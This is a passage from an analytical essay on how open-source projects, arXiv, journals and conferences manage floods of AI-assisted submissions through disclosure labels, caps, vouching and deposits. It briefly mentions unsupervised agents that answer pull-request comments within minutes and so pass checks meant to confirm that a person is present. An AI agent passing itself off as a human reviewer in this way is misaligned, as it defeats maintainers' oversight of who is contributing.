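| All 40 | 10 |
| 10 typical ones | 6 |
| 10 careful ones, with one fault among them | 5 |

With full disclosure, the maintainers find almost twice as many faults as they would by checking contributions at random. With a quarter of AI use disclosed, they gain very little. In the last row they do slightly worse than chance, because they concentrate on the people who least need checking. The last row may be close to what happens in practice, since contributors who read and follow the rules are probably more careful than the rest.

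A missing label is also poor evidence that a person wrote the change. If 10 of the 40 AI-assisted changes have a label, 30 of the 90 unlabelled changes are AI-assisted. Finding no label therefore lowers the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 40% to 33%.

Babka's objection helps explain why so few people disclose. The kernel's guidelines let a maintainer put AI-assisted work at the back of the queue, and experiments have found that disclosure also reduces trust. Pinchart is right that being caught hiding AI use reduces trust too, but that threat is weak if people are rarely caught.

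Punishing concealment can hurt honest contributors. The developers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promise no penalty for using AI but reject pull requests on suspicion of *undisclosed* use. A contributor who wrote everything by hand has nothing to disclose, so a maintainer who wrongly suspects AI will also think they are being dishonest.

It seems better to give contributors less reason to avoid disclosure. Maintainers could promise not to reject or delay work because of a label, and use the label only to choose what to test. They could also ask every contributor what they tested and which parts they are unsure about. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, suggested that the tag list what the model did, such as design, code or tests. This is more useful than knowing only that AI was involved, because a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the tests can check whether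 those tests would catch the original bug.

### Testing whether a contributor understands the work

Kernel and LLVM developers both expect contributors to understand what they submit and to answer questions about it. Asking questions used to be a fairly good test of understanding, because someone who had copied code without understanding it would struggle to explain it. Now they can paste the question into a chatbot and may well get a correct answer.

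Suppose half of a project's new contributors understand their code and the other half rely on a chatbot. Those who understand it answer a reviewer's question correctly 95% of the time, and those who rely on a chatbot do so 85% of the time. After a correct answer, the chance that the contributor understands the code rises only from 50% to 53%. A wrong answer lowers it to 25%. As models improve, fewer people will answer wrongly, and a correct answer will be even weaker evidence of understanding.

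Seventy-eight of the policies ban AI-written replies, but this doesn't solve the problem because it's hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short technical comment. Some projects only check that a person is present. The developers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that appear automated and close them after three days unless a person responds. This should remove many abandoned submissions, but an agent that monitors its pull requests could reply within minutes.

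A live conversation is a stronger test. A maintainer could share a screen with the contributor, change one condition in the code and ask what would happen. But this takes time, and it is hard on people who are nervous, live in a distant time zone or don't speak the language well. It might be worthwhile before accepting a 10,000-line module or giving someone permission to alter the main code, but it is hardly worthwhile for a small fix.

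How much the test matters depends on why the maintainer is asking. If the maintainer wants to know why a function checks for an empty list, a correct answer is useful even if a chatbot wrote it, and the maintainer can confirm it by running the code. If the maintainer wants someone to look after the module for the next five years, a chatbot's answer is almost useless. Koolstra applies a similar distinction when reviewing beginners' kernel patches. The clean-up work is often simple enough for a language model, and the point of reviewing it is to encourage people who may stay. A maintainer would learn more about whether a contributor will stay by watching them handle bugs in their own code for a few months than by asking any set of questions.

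## Limits on volume and access

Gatekeepers with too many submissions don't have time to question every contributor, and some reject work without reading it. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) quotes a letter from a journal that declined his team's paper because its reviewers could not keep up with a "dramatic increase" in submissions. The editors mentioned no fault in the paper. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

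If a gatekeeper has to ration attention anyway, a published rule at least lets authors know the method in advance. Many of the newer rules apply whether or not AI wrote the work.

### Counts, standing and proof of effort

Some rules cap how many submissions one person may send. Others depend on the sender's standing, such as whether a project has accepted their work before or whether an established member will recommend them. A third group requires the sender to show effort before submitting, for example by running tests or getting the maintainers to agree to an idea.

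| Rule | What it uses | Does it matter who the sender is? |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers a month for everyone | Count | No |
| Three open pull requests for outsiders | Count and standing | Partly |
| A recommendation from an established author | Standing | Yes |
| Pull requests from team members only | Standing | Yes |
| A test that fails before the change and passes after it | Proof of effort | No |
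| Agreement on the idea before any code | Proof of effort | No |
| A fee or deposit | Payment | Not formally, but it is harder for poorer senders |

A test of a contributor's standing replaces one kind of author-based screening with another. It can admit a regular contributor who sends AI output without reading it, and exclude a stranger who writes every line by hand. Setting the same cap on submissions for everyone treats both alike, but the gatekeeper still has to know which submissions come from the same person.

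### arXiv's cap

arXiv is the largest preprint server, with about three million papers, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics. Its moderators check that a paper meets minimum scholarly standards before it goes online, but they don't referee it. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts their number at about 300, all volunteers.

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement of its new limits. The latest figure is about 135 papers per moderator in one month. Those papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly two for every nine submissions.

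Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send up to two new papers per calendar month. According to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects together, and rejected papers count towards it. Papers that a co-author submits don't count. A limit of three active submissions at a time, in place since 2024, still applies. After a paper's fifth version, a separate limit allows one revision a week.

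Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit unclear. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

arXiv also presents the cap as a matter of fairness. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv complained of papers with little in them, of authors who split one study into several papers, and of dense AI-written text. It still lets authors use AI if they disclose it, so a careful AI user and someone who writes unaided have the same allowance.

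The cap followed several narrower measures. In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. Review articles summarise a field and position papers argue for a view, so a language model can produce either without doing any new research. The rule applies to these types of paper regardless of who wrote them. It also leaves judging them to journals and conferences, and Turner found that some of these no longer have enough reviewers.

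Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for people whom moderators catch submitting AI slop. The endorsement rule, by contrast, applies to every newcomer, whatever their paper contains.

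Other servers have gone further. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, has a moratorium on technical AI research. Cutts notes that OSF Preprints, a general-purpose server, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025.

### The first month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September. It is tempting to conclude that the cap failed, but one month's total can't show this.

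Submissions had been growing by about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so some rise was likely anyway. October also tends to be busy. In 2024, arXiv's submissions rose 17%, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. The same increase in 2026 would have meant about 47,000 papers, so the cap may have prevented around 5,000. But this estimate relies on a single earlier year, and the cap may have prevented hardly any.

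The cap could never have reduced the total by much, because it affects only people who would have sent more than two papers. If 2,000 people would each have sent four, limiting them to two would remove 4,000 papers, about a tenth of the monthly total, and fewer if their co-authors submitted the rest. The number of people sending one or two papers can also keep growing under the cap.

If the aim is to save moderators' time, arXiv would do better to track the number of support tickets, the share of papers that moderators reject and how long a good paper waits than the total number of papers. Moderators might have less work if arXiv lost 4,000 bad papers and gained 6,000 ordinary ones, even though the total would rise. arXiv could compare the three measures before and after October, separately for people who used to exceed the cap and people who didn't.

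Even paper counts can be misleading. A blog post called *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) used arXiv's search page to count papers in hep-th, a category for theoretical high-energy physics. It found 659 for January 2025 and 1,137 for January 2026, and suggested that AI might be responsible. Fowlie simulated a field with a constant 250 papers a month and found that such a search would still show a surge in the latest months. The search lists a revised paper under the date of its revision, so older months lose papers as authors update them, while the latest months still have nearly all of theirs. The official series, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), counts new submissions in the month they arrive, so this effect doesn't explain the doubling since 2024. But a small difference in counting method between the September and October figures could account for much of the 4.4%.

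### Whether volunteers now set the pace of science

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the cap. arXiv used to restrain only a few extreme cases, but now its volunteers' available time determines how much research can enter the shared record. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and the people working fastest will reach the limit first. She considers this work human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

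She is right that human reading time shouldn't set a permanent limit if machines can do some of the checking. But arXiv hasn't capped the total number of papers, and a limit of two a month still allows one person 24 a year. A researcher can also post a third paper on another site, though fewer people may see it there. Cuts questions whether more papers mean more progress, and suggests that a slower pace might encourage authors to submit only what is worth reading.

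Avasthi's point about who pays for the cap is harder to answer. Dietterich blames a small share of authors, yet the limit applies to everyone. She gives the example of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Growth has also been uneven. By her account, submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, but that category was already so large in 2024 that six times as many papers would exceed arXiv's whole total.)

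A yearly allowance would deal with some of these cases. If arXiv allowed 24 papers a year instead of two a month, the laboratory could post its three papers together, while someone sending four every month would run out by the end of June. But a careless author could send all 24 on the first day, so arXiv would probably need a looser monthly limit as well.

Counting rejected papers toward the monthly limit is fair in one sense, because a bad paper uses a moderator's time whether or not it goes online. But an author who risks an unusual paper may lose half a month's allowance because one volunteer disliked it. An author can withdraw a paper before arXiv announces it without losing the slot, so Avasthi expects people to censor themselves.

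She would prefer arXiv to ask for evidence of how the authors did the research, such as raw data, code and instrument records. Machines would then check whether the data reproduce the statistics. Papers with such evidence would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This would help with experimental work, although an AI system can invent data that produce the right statistics. A pure mathematician may have nothing to attach except the proof.

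### Co-authors and extra accounts

arXiv counts only the person who submits a paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different members submit, and Avasthi reports that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate. A paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can do the same. With five accounts it can send ten papers a month.

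The cap therefore favours large groups. A laboratory with ten members who can all submit has room for 20 papers a month, while a researcher who works alone has room for two. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output. The cap will seriously hinder the honest ones who work alone and inconvenience those who have colleagues.

The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) instead counts each paper toward the limit of every one of its authors. PMRA's *Journal Policy Update* (2026) describes a one-year pilot that began in July 2026. Under the pilot, each author will be able to submit up to three manuscripts in 2027. An author whose first two are both desk-rejected must wait until the next year to submit another. If either went to reviewers, the author can submit a third, whatever the reviewers decided.

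Limiting how many papers can list the same author makes it pointless to rotate submitters, and people who send weaker papers run out of chances sooner. But it can hurt co-authors. Under a limit of three, for example, a student can't submit a paper written with a supervisor who is already listed on three others. The student might leave the supervisor's name off, which would make the author list less accurate.

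Limits based on authors' qualifications create a different temptation, which is to list a qualified person who didn't contribute. For its 2027 conference, ICLR will allow each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author, so they added to reviewers' work without providing anyone to help with it. A newcomer can still submit one paper. Someone who wants to submit five could invite a qualified reviewer to be listed as an author on the other four, and the conference would have trouble telling whether that person had worked on them.

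Extra accounts used to get around a cap are a bigger problem on sites like GitHub, where anyone can open one in minutes. On arXiv, new accounts are harder to use because each needs an endorsement from an established author. A cap that applies regardless of a contributor's standing may therefore work only if new accounts must pass a test of standing, which also burdens honest beginners.

### DataFusion's limit on open requests

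Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes what happened when Apache DataFusion tried several measures at once. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

After a public discussion, the maintainers set a limit of three open requests at a time, not counting drafts, for contributors who don't have permission to change the main code. Lamb finds that this makes people choose what matters to them and explain why. Team members have no such limit, so the rule depends on a contributor's standing as well as the number of requests.

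Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, a cap on open requests ties contributors' output to the reviewers' pace. An outsider limited to three open requests can send about three a week if the maintainers take a week to answer, and only three in total if they never answer. But closing a bad request frees a place for another, so a careless sender whose requests are rejected within minutes can keep sending more all day. arXiv's cap prevents this by counting rejected work.

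DataFusion's maintainers used a script to label "prolific" authors who were probably putting little effort into each pull request. They closed these authors' requests much sooner if review comments went unanswered or the replies were plainly unedited AI output. They also told agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and closed unsupervised ones more quickly. This last rule depends on how someone made the work, so DataFusion's measures as a whole are not neutral about AI.

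Automated tests for contributors' pull requests used to run on computing capacity that the Apache Software Foundation shares among its projects, and on some days a test waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to the contributors' own GitHub accounts, which reduced the wait to minutes. Contributors now use their own computing allowance, whether their code is handwritten or AI-generated.

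The number of open requests was still rising in December. As with arXiv, nobody knows how fast it would have risen without the limits. A limit of three per account also can't cap the total while new accounts keep arriving, since 200 outsiders with three open requests each would have 600 between them.

Lamb has also begun asking for changes to requests that other reviewers have already approved, because some maintainers seem to approve code solely on an AI agent's recommendation. One request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the changes in the final version were much clearer. Such reviews improve the code but take up time that the limits were meant to save.

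### Closing projects to outsiders

Until February 2026, projects on GitHub had no setting to turn pull requests off. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes two new options. A project can now disable pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones, or restrict opening them to collaborators with permission to change its code. Under the second option, anyone can still read and comment on them.

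In June, GitHub also added limits on pull requests. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents them as a way for maintainers to manage the volume they receive. Fewer open requests at a project that uses a limit would be weak evidence that the limit cuts down noise, since the project may also have started closing requests faster. As with bans, a comparison with similar projects that had no limit would be more convincing. GitHub would also need to check whether the blocked senders had moved on to other projects.

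tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, closed to outsiders before GitHub offered these settings. In January 2026 its developers announced that they would automatically close pull requests from external contributors, and described this as a temporary policy. Many of the requests they had been getting were AI-generated and showed little understanding of the code, and their authors often didn't respond to comments.

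Its founder, Steve Ruiz, admitted he was partly to blame. He had been using an AI tool to expand his rough notes into issues, some of which were wrong, and contributors had then given those issues to their own agents. He also wondered why he would want strangers to write code now that writing it had become the easy part. Outsiders could still report bugs and discuss ideas, a similar arrangement to Flue's.

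A closed project can do very well. SQLite, a database program that runs on almost every phone, has long had a small team and generally doesn't accept outside patches. Closing a project excludes outside patches whether or not AI wrote them, so maintainers don't have to suspect anyone of using it. It is also the strictest possible test of standing, because even a good patch doesn't get an outsider past it. A project that closes needs some other way to find new maintainers.

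### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, released a system called Vouch in February 2026 for projects that want to stay open to some outsiders. A project keeps a text file of people its maintainers have vouched for or denounced, and a program can close pull requests from anyone without a vouch. At Ghostty, a newcomer starts a discussion, explains in their own words what they want to change, and waits for a maintainer to approve them.

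The first step is a small proof of effort that gives the newcomer lasting standing. This saves maintainers time if they can judge a person from a paragraph faster than they can judge a patch. But a chatbot can write the paragraph, and a maintainer who suspects this has the same problem as with any other short text. A vouch is also weak evidence of the quality of the person's later requests, and of their intentions, since Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in xz, would easily have got one.

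Projects can also share their lists, so that a vouch at one project counts at another and a good contributor doesn't have to start again at each one. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If one maintainer denounces someone after wrongly suspecting AI use, ten other projects might close that person's requests without looking at the evidence. A project that imports a list could avoid much of this by accepting other projects' vouches but deciding on denunciations itself.

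### Tests and prior discussion

Proof of effort is most useful when a maintainer can check it without trusting the sender. A maintainer can rerun a test, but a screenshot may be fake, and a statement that "all tests pass" may be false.

Tests can't show that a change is worth having. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. People write such code too. Asking contributors to discuss an idea before they write the code is a better way to catch this than testing.

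Suppose 100 people want to change a project, and the maintainers would welcome 20 of the changes. Reviewing every patch at an hour each would take 100 hours. If the maintainers first spend five minutes on a proposal from each person, then review only the 20 patches they want, the work takes about 28 hours. The other 80 people also avoid writing code the maintainers don't want.

That advantage would shrink if proposals became as numerous as patches are now. With 1,000 proposals, the maintainers would spend 83 hours just reading them. Prior discussion is also excessive for a spelling correction or a four-line bug fix, because the patch may take less time to read than a proposal. A project could reasonably require prior discussion only for changes above a certain size.

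### Fees and deposits

Submission fees would make senders pay some of the cost of review. Many economics and finance journals have charged them for decades. The AI conference IJCAI announced a $100 fee for each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting, but waived it if none of the paper's authors had another submission. Software projects have rarely tried fees, and Stenberg rejected the idea for curl.

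A deposit that the project returns for good work is easier on careful contributors than a fee. Let *d* be the deposit, which the sender loses if the project rejects the work. With *p*, *R* and *c* again standing for the chance of acceptance, its value and the cost of producing the work, sending pays if

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*d* > *c*, or *p* > (*c* + *d*)/(*R* + *d*).

In the earlier example, acceptance is worth ten hours and the work takes ten minutes, so without a charge, a submission is worth sending if it has a 1.7% chance of acceptance. A deposit worth one hour of the sender's time raises this threshold to 10.6%, and a fee of the same size raises it to 11.7%. The two deter bad work about equally, but a contributor with a 60% chance of acceptance loses money worth 24 minutes of their time on average with the deposit, compared with a full hour with the fee.

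A fixed deposit deters low earners more than high earners. A $20 deposit is one hour's pay for someone who earns $20 an hour and ten hours' pay for someone who earns $2. If acceptance is still worth ten hours to the second person, they would need a 51% chance of it before sending anything. Many people also can't easily make international card payments. A project could waive the deposit for them, but it would then have to check who qualifies.

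The maintainers would also have to decide when to return the deposit. If they return it only for accepted work, an honest researcher who reports a suspected flaw and is wrong loses the money and may not report the next one. If they return it for any report made in good faith, they have to judge the sender's intentions and deal with complaints. People misled by a chatbot will expect to get the deposit back, so it won't deter their first bad report, though losing it may deter a second.

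A deposit seems most practical where money already changes hands, as in a bug bounty where a company handles the payments. A volunteer project could try a small deposit and let people choose between paying it and waiting longer for a review. The project could usefully record how many good reports it lost, as well as how many bad ones.
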